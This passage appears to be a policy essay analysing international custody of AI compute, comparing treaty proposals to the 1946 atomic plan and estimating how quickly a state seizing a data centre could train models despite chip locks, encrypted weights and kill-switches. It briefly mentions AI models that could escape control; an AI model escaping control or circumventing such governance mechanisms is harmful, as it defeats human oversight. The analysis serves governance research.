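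This arrangement would come fairly close to a strategic balance among the partners, although the blueprint chooses the sites for other reasons. If five countries each hosted a gigafactory of equal size, a host that seized one would have a fifth of the total, and in the siting model it would soon lose its lead if the others responded. The balance would not extend beyond the partnership, which would not include the United States. By the blueprint's figures, the United States has about 15 times as much AI compute as the EU.

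### A few remote sites and an off-switch

A more drastic proposal, published on an online forum, would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR). It would gather most of the world's advanced chips at a few guarded sites, starting with existing large data centres and merging them over time. Its executive would at first have broad powers to act quickly, modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community. Member states could use the AI systems the organization developed for approved purposes, under observation.

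The organisation could punish a member by withdrawing its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power in general. These penalties would have little effect on a host that had seized the chips. Member states would therefore also have an off-switch, which about 30 percent of them could use together. In the proposal, this figure is illustrative and could be higher, perhaps above half. As a last resort, states with suitable missiles could destroy a site. The sites would be far from cities so that a strike would kill few people.

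Unlike the Security Council veto, which lets one permanent member block action, the off-switch lets a minority of members act. With 20 members and a threshold of 30 percent, six could act, so a violator could prevent a shutdown only if 15 governments, including its own, refused. But six governments could also shut down computers that the other 14 depended on, for reasons of their own. A higher threshold would reduce that danger but make it easier to protect a violator, and the proposal does not give a figure that avoids both problems.

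The threat of a missile strike would be more convincing against a weak host country than a strong one. The United States and China would be the obvious hosts, since so many of the chips are already there, but along with Russia they are among the countries best able to bomb a data centre. A strike on either could start a nuclear war. Acheson had the same objection to Baruch's penalties. The proposal argues that a strike would come only after a series of smaller measures, and that the attacked country would have good reasons not to respond with nuclear weapons, but it concedes uncertainty about whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

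### Inspected data centres under national ownership

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Superintelligence here means AI much more capable than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods.

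Under the draft, private owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are if their countries declared them and admitted inspectors. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared site. Owners of smaller groups might have to send their chips to a bigger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each country would update its list of chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

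The 1946 consultants rejected inspection of national plants because an inspector would learn little from finding one in operation. The draft treaty adopts part of their solution without international ownership. Any unmonitored cluster above the limit would be a violation whatever its use, so inspectors would not have to prove intent. The problem would remain at declared sites, because the same chips can run an existing model, which is allowed, or train a new one, which may not be. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to tell the difference. Scher and colleagues hope that devices built into the chips will eventually do some of this monitoring, but they expect reliable ones to take two to five years to develop.

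A big data centre would be hard to hide. According to the draft, intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents from their size, power use and public records. They might or might not find sites with 1,000, and clusters below 100 would probably be quite difficult to find. Enforcing the limit of 16 would therefore depend heavily on sales records, police work and informers, and on each government's willingness to search its own territory honestly.

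The treaty would have an Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first. Either could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections, and the Council could take new action only if both agreed. Article III also has the Council approve inspections of suspected secret sites, so taken alone it would let a country suspected of hiding a site block the inspection. The proposal includes the veto on the view that neither country would join without it. Each government would also keep watching the other with satellites and spies.

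After a violation, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the work by other means. According to the notes on the draft, concentrating chips at known sites would make them easier to disable if a member kept breaking the rules, and the members could go as far as destroying them. A state that knew this would have less reason to break the rules. But either superpower could veto a joint decision against itself, so the other would probably have to act alone.

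Scher and colleagues also discuss the objection that their plan leaves too little warning time. A country that abandoned the treaty could use the chips at once, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild if the coalition had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. The plan keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and it relies on inspection and the political will to enforce the treaty.

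### How much compute is dangerous

The 1946 consultants classed work as dangerous if it could contribute physically to a bomb. Most AI proposals classify training runs by their number of operations, measured in FLOP, because operations are fairly easy to count and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train existing models further. Forethought's project would set a limit a thousand times higher than the MIRI ban, reserving runs above 10^27 FLOP for itself or for developers with its permission.

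The two limits differ because the proposals have different aims. Forethought wants a monopoly on the most advanced AI development and would leave smaller models to the market. MIRI's researchers want to stop development before AI becomes dangerous. Nobody knows where that point is, so they chose a limit below the compute companies had already used. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP in training by mid-2025.

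Counting operations also makes it possible to calculate how long a group of chips needs to reach a limit. The MIRI draft assumes that an H100 does about 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second and that training uses half of this. For a group of N such chips, the time in seconds to do F operations is then

t = F / (N × 10^15)

| Size of cluster | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
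| 16 H100-equivalents | 7 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 4 months |

The first row shows why the draft sets the threshold at 16. An unmonitored cluster of that size could complete a small run in a week but would need two years to reach the banned size. The last row shows that the cap alone would do little to slow a large data centre that escaped inspection, because the centre could exceed the cap in an afternoon. The figures assume that chips work together equally well in any number, but in practice large groups lose some efficiency.

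A fixed limit also becomes less strict every year. Citing earlier research, Scher and colleagues estimate that training methods improve enough each year to cut the operations needed for the same performance to about a third. At that rate, after five years a run of about 4 × 10^21 FLOP would give the performance that took 10^24 at the start, and it would need no approval. After about two and a half years, one H100 would do the work that takes 16 today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design on which most current language models rely, cut the necessary operations by an estimated factor of seven.

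For this reason the MIRI draft would ban some research on training methods as well as large training runs, though it concedes that banning research is usually a bad idea. It also acknowledges signs that developers can now improve a model's results by using more computing power when people use the model instead of when it is trained, which a limit on training does not cover. The equivalent problem for the 1946 plan would have been controlling the production of plutonium, only for someone to find a way to get a bigger explosion from the same amount.

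Someone therefore has to adjust the limits, and the consultants of 1946 never settled who. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. This allows a quick response to a sudden discovery, though either superpower could end the change a month later. Forethought would leave changes to the project itself, in which the United States would have a majority of the votes. The IOCCR's authority would expand automatically to cover ever smaller runs as training became more efficient.

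### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of American forecasters, published *AI 2040*, another plan for inspected national data centres. The report, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, presents its recommended course of action, Plan A, as a story in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project does not claim to predict that this will happen.

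Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, explains the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each would send auditors to the other's sites, and monitoring equipment would show both governments what the chips were doing. Existing companies would keep training and selling models below a ceiling on capabilities, which the two countries would raise together and by the same amount. Other countries that followed the rules would get access to the models, a share of the wealth and data centres on their own territory, but they would have little say.

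The forecasters estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Plan A assumes the worst case for the rest, that a government has hidden them and is using them to build a military AI. According to Alexander, the forecasters calculate that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, so the agreement should achieve its purpose before then.

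The MIRI draft could hardly work with a remainder this large. Abecassis and colleagues put China's AI compute in October 2025 at 231,000 H100-equivalents, of which 1.5 percent is about 3,500. By the formula above, those chips could do 10^24 FLOP in three to four days but would need about nine years for 10^27. How serious a 1.5 percent leak is depends on which limit marks the danger and how quickly training methods improve. The number of chips has grown since October 2025, so the same percentage would now be a larger number of chips.

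The AI Futures Project's Plan A treats research in nearly the opposite way from the MIRI draft. It would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. If the deal collapsed, no country would be far ahead in methods. However, a secret project could use the same public research. Alexander mentions some easy ways to slow algorithmic progress, but thinks stopping it might require authoritarian measures.

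He expects the agreement to fail eventually, and cites as precedents the American–Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, the last of which expired in 2026, and the 2015 agreement with Iran. Until then, under Plan A, very capable AI systems kept in guarded data centres would work on making more advanced AI safe. Meanwhile, the two countries would deliberately enter what the forecasters call "mutually assured compute destruction". The phrase comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return, and implies that each government could destroy the other's data centres.

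When a country already owns a data centre, the nearest equivalent to seizing an ADA plant is expelling the auditors or cutting off the monitoring equipment. Either would be as easy to see as a seizure, provided that the treaty allowed no excuse for it. But the country's own engineers would already be running the data centre, so the country would not lose the time that the 1946 plan expected a host to spend replacing foreign staff.

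### What governments have said

Critics of Plan A have mostly attacked its political assumptions. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* praised the plan's optimism about economic growth, but compared it to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside politics, personal interest and greed. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that China would want the agreement because it would give Chinese companies access to American methods and time to catch up, and that the American government would probably refuse it for the same reason. It adds that if the terms preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see them as a way to hold China back.

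The Baruch Plan met a similar difficulty, with the Soviet Union in China's position. Plan A answers that both governments would come to fear an uncontrolled race more than a tie. The MIRI researchers wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to stop, and proposed starting with small steps, such as exchanging information, that might later lead to a full treaty.

By September 2026, fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After they met, the American government announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported that month. Such a channel might warn one government about an accident in the other country, but it gives neither control over the other's chips,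 and a dialogue does not commit either side to accept inspectors.

China's top diplomat said in mid-2026 that Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Semafor. Such an organisation could set standards or train engineers without owning or inspecting data centres. The EU's gigafactories involve more sharing, since EU public money supports machines in several member states, but they are meant to give Europe more computing power and do not restrict anyone else's.

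### Spreading the chips or gathering them

The 1946 plan needed many host countries of roughly equal strength, but AI compute is far from evenly distributed. If the United States has 75 percent and violates the agreement, all the other countries responding together have only 25 percent and never catch up. Other countries would need six times their present compute to reduce the American share to a third, even if the United States added none. Moving existing chips abroad would be quicker, but an American government would have to agree to give up most of its lead, as the 1946 plan would have required with Oak Ridge and Hanford.

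None of the five recent proposals fully adopts the old principle. Forethought's comes closest among those that include the United States, because it deliberately puts half the project's compute in other countries, although one host would still hold half, which is too much for a balance. Abecassis and colleagues would spread sites among the partners for independence from foreign suppliers. Plan A would equalise what the United States and China are allowed to build and give other countries their own data centres. It keeps the aim that nobody should gain a lead, but pursues it mainly through a shared ceiling and public research.

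The MIRI draft and the IOCCR would instead gather chips at fewer sites, which are easier to inspect and disable. Fewer places would also hold the weights of the most advanced models, so thieves would have fewer opportunities. Khan's theft from the Urenco partnership supports the concern about theft. MIRI's researchers would gather the chips within each country, leaving the United States and China with their existing shares. The IOCCR would gather them across borders, so it would matter far more which countries hosted its few sites. With three equal sites in three countries, a host that seized its site would keep its lead permanently if either of the other two refused to respond.

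Supporters of concentration can reply that they would switch off or destroy a violator's chips rather than try to match its output, and that one large target is better for this purpose than twenty small ones. Security would then depend on the off-switch and on governments willing to use force, rather than on the siting plan. Under the 1946 plan, each state could have responded at home without a vote.

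| Proposal | Who owns the chips | Where they stand | What others could do after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, 2026 | An international project with a 52 percent American share | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Use off-switches, withhold their parts of the weights |
| Abecassis and colleagues, 2025 | Member countries, which pool them | Several sites in member countries | Rely on compute at the remaining sites |
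| IOCCR | An international organisation controls most of them | A few remote sites | Withdraw access, use an off-switch with about 30 percent of members, strike with missiles |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Their present owners | Declared sites in each country, fewer if inspectors ask | Impose sanctions, disable or destroy chips |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Companies and governments in each country | Licensed "whitesites", including some in other countries | Destroy the violator's compute |

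## What a state would gain by seizing an AI data centre

A state that seized one of the ADA's plants would have had machines for making bomb material but no bomb, and other states could have acted while it made one. A state that seizes an AI data centre might find a finished model already running there, and it could train a new one once its engineers controlled the chips. The 1946 consultants wanted a seizure to raise a clear alarm, give the host no lead and leave other states enough time to respond. The last condition is the hardest to meet for a data centre.

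### What the host finds on the first day

The host gets chips that already work together, whereas building the same data centre itself would take years. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a large data centre takes from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States to 42 in Germany to go from project approval to the first running chips. These figures leave out the early work on land and planning. A seizure skips all of this, as seizing a separation plant would have done in 1946.

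The host usually gets the electricity as well, because the data centre draws it from the host's grid. It is less likely to keep the staff. A big training run needs engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together and replace the ones that fail, and foreign engineers may leave. Losing them would matter less to a host whose own companies helped to run the site.

The model weights are the most important thing a state could gain. If they are on site and the host can read them, it can run the model at once, so there is no warning time. It can also copy the weights to other computers, and a later strike on the data centre would not destroy those copies. If the site is partway through a training run, it will also hold saved copies of the unfinished model, which engineers keep so they can restart after a fault. A host with the training program could finish the run itself.

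### How long a new model takes

A host that finds no usable weights has to train a model of its own. The formula based on the MIRI draft credited each H100 with 10^15 useful operations a second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives that figure as the chip's full speed on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so assume that they do useful work 40 percent of the time. The time in seconds is then

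t = F / (0.4 × N × 10^15)

A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents does 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second. It would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's cap, in about 7 hours. A run of 10^26 would take about 29 days, and one of 10^27, Forethought's limit, about 289 days.

In the earlier example, other governments needed 92 days to notice a seizure, decide what to do and act. The host would have finished the 10^26 run two months before they acted, and the 10^24 run before they noticed the seizure. Changing an existing model takes even less time. The MIRI draft allows 10^23 FLOP for that, which this data centre could use up in about 42 minutes.

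The formula also gives the largest site that would leave a year's warning. It could hold about 8,000 H100-equivalents if the dangerous run is 10^26 FLOP, or about 80 if the run is 10^24. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites may miss sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A host might therefore hide a site as large as the biggest one that an authority could safely build there.

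These times cover only the computing. The host also needs training data and working programs, and large runs can fail, so engineers test their methods on smaller ones first. But the host could do most of this preparation before the seizure, just as a state could design a bomb before it seized an enrichment plant.

Better training methods will also reduce the computing time. If they halve the compute needed about every eight months, as Egan (2025) writes in *Global Compute and National Security*, two years of progress would cut the 29 days to less than four.

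### Locks that could replace the delay

Since the work no longer takes long, several proposals would build the delay into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that controls everything going in and out. The second processor would have to install a new software update regularly, for example every three months, or it would stop the chip. After a seizure, the other states would stop issuing updates.

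However, a host would seize the site just after an update, when it would have almost three months of computing left, enough for three runs of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Preventing even one such run would require updating the chips at least every 29 days, and preventing a run of 10^24 FLOP would require an update every 7 hours. Petrie and colleagues would let the states in charge change the interval. A shorter interval gives better protection, but a broken cable or a diplomatic quarrel could then shut down computers that hospitals and banks rely on. The same design could require a separate licence for each large training run, so that unlicensed chips could go on running existing models. The design would then have to detect a large run that the host had disguised as many small ones.

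To defeat the lock, the host could try to open the enclosures without triggering the mechanism that erases each chip's secret keys. That mechanism could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Alternatively, the host could look for a flaw in the software or steal the key used to prove that an update is genuine. A state that holds 100,000 chips can ruin several hundred while it learns, whereas a thief with one stolen chip gets one attempt. Opening the enclosures would still be slow because the host would have to repeat it on every chip, while a software flaw or a stolen key might unlock them all at once.

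Encryption protects the weights rather than the chips. Under the design of Petrie and colleagues, weights could leave a chip only in encrypted form, and perhaps only chips that the states had approved could decrypt them. Several states could also split the key, as Forethought proposes for its founders. One standard method encodes the key as a point on a curve. Suppose the key is 7 and using it requires any two of three states. A trusted computer picks a random straight line that has the value 7 at zero, such as 7 + 3x, and gives the states its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point alone fits every possible key. To require six states out of nine, the computer uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

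Splitting the key protects weights in storage. A chip has to decrypt them to run the model, so the enclosure must keep the host from reading them in the chip's memory. If the model is running when the soldiers arrive, the host can keep using it until the next update is due, because the states have already given their approval. Encryption also doesn't stop a host from training a new model on the chips.

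Other proposals rely on an off-switch that foreign governments could operate. Koopmanschap and Barten found kill-switches in four of the eight proposals they compared. If the switch works by sending a command, the host can disconnect the site before the command arrives. The chips must therefore also stop when they receive no signal, which means they again need regular updates. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from one place, and they treat this as the reliable last resort. But this works only while the operator or the inspectors control the building, and a seizure would give that control to the host.

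Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss a simpler measure that resembles denaturing. Engineers would connect chips at high speed only in small groups, such as 128, with very slow links between the groups. Each group could run an existing model, since text takes up little data, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. To do that, a host would first have to get network equipment and rewire the site. The measure does not depend on keeping a key secret, but it would not delay a host that only wanted to run a model it had found there.

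Most of this technology was not ready when researchers last assessed it in detail. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the measures they studied needed years of research, and that existing chips might not be secure against a well-resourced state. They thought engineers could design and test one version of the sealed device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, so it would be due about now if work had started at once. They also thought the limits on links between chips would need only minor changes to existing technology. Petrie and colleagues were confident in April 2025 that some variant of their design was feasible, but warned that early versions might have to compromise on security. A mechanism that delays a company or a criminal gang might still fail against a state that has seized the building.

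### Whether everyone would notice

If a host sent troops into a data centre and expelled its foreign staff, the owners would know within minutes, and the building could not be moved or hidden. Under a treaty that allowed no excuse for it, such a takeover would be as clear a warning as the consultants wanted. Copying the weights would give no such warning, because the originals would still be there, as they were after Khan copied the centrifuge designs. A host could also tighten its control gradually, for instance by requiring local managers, then access to the records, then a share of the computing time, without doing anything that looked like a seizure.

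An honest host may also have good reasons to take over a data centre in an emergency. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and several large banks in the UAE reported disruption, according to *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's Hardware). A government under attack might well send its own engineers and soldiers to the site. Foreign owners who lost contact with it could not tell at first whether a drone or the host had cut them off. A takeover in a war zone would therefore be weaker evidence of cheating, and a treaty would need rules for such emergencies, as it would for a nuclear plant.

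### How unevenly countries share the chips

Epoch AI's count of known AI clusters in May 2025 agrees with Abecassis and colleagues' national shares of about 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. Epoch AI also calculated that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent early in 2024. Some of their chips are in other countries, so a state that seized a data centre outside the United States would usually be taking an American company's chips.

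An authority that set out to balance countries' shares of AI compute would first have to measure them, and the figures for China are the least certain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. That implies a total of roughly 2 million, more than eight times the 231,000 that Abecassis and colleagues gave for October 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data on chip owners, attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to China, or under 6 percent, but another 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners.

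The siting model's catch-up formula shows what these shares would mean if each country seized all the AI compute on its soil and all the others responded after 30 days. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so a single site with 250,000 has about 1.5 percent of the total.

| Who seizes | Share of world compute | Largest lead, in days of world output | Day on which the lead ends |
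|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75 percent | grows without limit | never |
| China | 15 percent | 4.5 | 36 |
| EU, acting as one | 5 percent | 1.5 | 32 |
| Host of one site with 250,000 H100-equivalents | 1.5 percent | 0.4 | 30 to 31 |

By this measure a small host gains almost nothing. All the world's AI chips could do 10^26 FLOP in about four hours, so the other states could match the host's month of training within a day of deciding to. The model also leaves out new chips. According to Stanford HAI, world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so if the host could not buy more chips, its share would fall by more than two thirds in a year.

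A small lead is reassuring only if the danger is that one state gets ahead. A model that could escape control or help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if other countries can train one too. Proposals such as MIRI's mainly address this second danger, so for them the siting of data centres cannot provide the security that the siting of atomic plants was meant to provide in the 1946 plan.

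### When a head start grows

The siting model assumes that each plant makes the same amount every day. This suits reactors, because the plutonium they have already made does not speed up production, but an AI model may help its owner develop better models. Egan expects compute advantages to reinforce themselves, since a country with more compute can also run more of the experiments that make training more efficient. Petrie and colleagues mention the fear that AI could speed up AI research so much that a leading state would quickly gain a massive advantage.

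A small change to the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each side's methods improve so that its chips do twice as much useful work every T days, counting from the day it starts using its AI for research. The host, with share s, starts on day 0 and the others on day d. On day t the host's output is s × 2^(t/T), and the others' is (1 − s) × 2^((t − d)/T). Both grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them never changes, and the host stays ahead permanently if

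s > 1 / (1 + 2^(d/T))

With a delay of 30 days, the results are as follows.

| Time for methods to double output | Share above which the host stays ahead |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 48 percent |
| 30 days | 33 percent |
| 10 days | 11 percent |
| 5 days | 1.5 percent |

The first row uses Egan's doubling time of eight months. At that pace a head start of 30 days barely matters, and the 1946 rule that no host should have close to half the capacity still holds. If AI research sped up until methods doubled output every 10 days, China's 15 percent would be enough for a permanent lead. If they doubled it every five days, one site with 250,000 H100-equivalents would almost be enough. The faster research goes, the less capacity each host could have, until no distribution of data centres could keep the hosts in balance.

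The model favours the host in two ways. It assumes that both sides improve equally fast, although the other states would have far more compute for experiments. It also assumes that methods stay secret, but Egan notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched an OpenAI model just over four months after its release. Copying helps less if the leader's methods improve every few days, because what the others copy is already out of date.

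An international authority could also remove one source of the host's lead by keeping copies of the model weights in several countries. Unlike seizing plutonium, seizing weights does not take them from their owner if another copy exists, so the host would gain a model that the other countries also had. But each additional copy would give thieves another target.

### American chips in the Gulf

American companies are building data centres in the Gulf, which puts valuable chips on foreign soil where the host state could seize them. These data centres are not under international custody, since no body that answers to several states controls them. In May 2025 the United States agreed to let the UAE buy the equivalent of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to media reports cited in Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati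 AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there. The plan was for a 5-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia was to get about 1 gigawatt, starting with 18,000 chips.

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank for about $30 billion. Its first 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026. El Colombiano's undated *Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes that phase as almost finished, but The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) described its progress as unclear in late October. The rest of the campus is still only planned.

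A 200-megawatt site is large. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that by December 2025 OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts. That is about 250,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's conversion. For the site's later stages, Epoch AI gives very rough figures based on planned power and completion dates. The training times below assume 40 percent useful work.

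| Stage | H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 megawatts | 250,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| Stargate UAE, 1 gigawatt | 2.5 million | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |
| Whole campus, 5 gigawatts | 20 million | 2 minutes | 3.5 hours | 35 hours |

The last row is the most doubtful, because it assumes that all the chips could work on one run. Just Security gives a lower figure for the full campus, 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips, which is closer to 6 million H100-equivalents. Even then, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about five days.

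The United States got some safeguards in return for the chips. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Soon after the deals, Just Security wrote that it was unclear what the American government could demand to know about the use of the chips, what security rules would apply, who could log in remotely, and what the penalties for violations would be. Some commentators had suggested "data embassies", in which American law would apply to data stored in the Gulf, but this arrangement would only make a seizure plainly illegal and could not stop one.

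Just Security listed seizing the chips among the things a Gulf state might try if AI became important enough, and the UAE is well placed to do it. Its national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, controls G42, which leads the campus project. State-backed companies plan the power supply, which no foreign partner could easily turn off. At full load the campus would use about a quarter as much electricity as the country does now.

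Supporters of the deals can reply that the United States would still control the supply of new chips. This pressure is strongest at the start. After one year of steady deliveries, stopping the next year's shipment would deprive the UAE of as many chips as it already held. After five years, the loss would equal a fifth of its stock. Even so, chips age quickly while world capacity is growing this fast, so a host that lost its supplier would soon fall behind. A seizure would also put at risk the UAE's relationship with the United States, which helps to defend it and has troops at Al Dhafra Air Base, close to the Stargate site. That would restrain the present government more than one that had already broken with Washington.

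The documented attacks on data centres in the Gulf came from another country. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of Amazon's size, according to Tom's Hardware. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it did work for the American military. Amazon designs each of its cloud regions to survive the loss of one group of data centres, but the strikes disabled two of the three groups in the UAE.

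The Amazon sites were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reported that some customers had lost their data permanently. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a target, and in October a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards threatened AI sites across the region if the war resumed.

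The strikes offer some encouragement for the 1946 scheme. A few drones disabled large data centres for more than six months, so other states could probably shut down a seized one within days if they were willing to attack the host. That would be much faster than sanctions. But a host that expected an attack could copy the weights elsewhere first, so the attack would destroy only the chips.

The UAE's reaction would make such an attack harder. Reuters' sources said that planners now want to spread the rest of the campus over several places, put some facilities underground or inside mountains, and add air defences and blast-resistant concrete. These measures would protect the chips from Iran, and equally well from the United States if the UAE seized them. Spreading out the campus would help custody in one way, though. Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, so a host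 that seized several smaller sites might train more slowly than the table suggests.

### Could custody of compute still give warning?

Custody could still give useful warning if only a run of about 10^27 FLOP or more was dangerous, the host found no readable weights, and no site held more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. The run would then take 289 days, close to the consultants' year, and governments that needed 92 days to respond would have more than six months to spare. Most of the world's chips would also have to be elsewhere, and AI research would have to not speed up so much that a month's head start became permanent. Slow links between the chips would lengthen the warning further, and expiring licences could end the run early unless the host broke them.

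Custody could not give warning if a model already on the site was dangerous, or if a run of 10^24 FLOP was enough to make one. It would also fail at a site of several million H100-equivalents, where the host could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in days. The locks would have to provide nearly all the delay that uranium and plutonium once did. The host would hold every chip, and could use its own laboratories to break the locks, with as much time as it needed.

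Data centres in 2026 fit the pessimistic case better. Companies are building sites far larger than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and they put readable weights on them because they want to sell access to the models. Epoch AI lists a planned expansion at Abilene to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, which could do 10^27 FLOP in 38 days. An authority that wanted the longer warning would therefore need sites designed for custody, with fewer chips and slower links. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, the authority would also have to remove half the chips from each site every eight months to keep the warning time the same.
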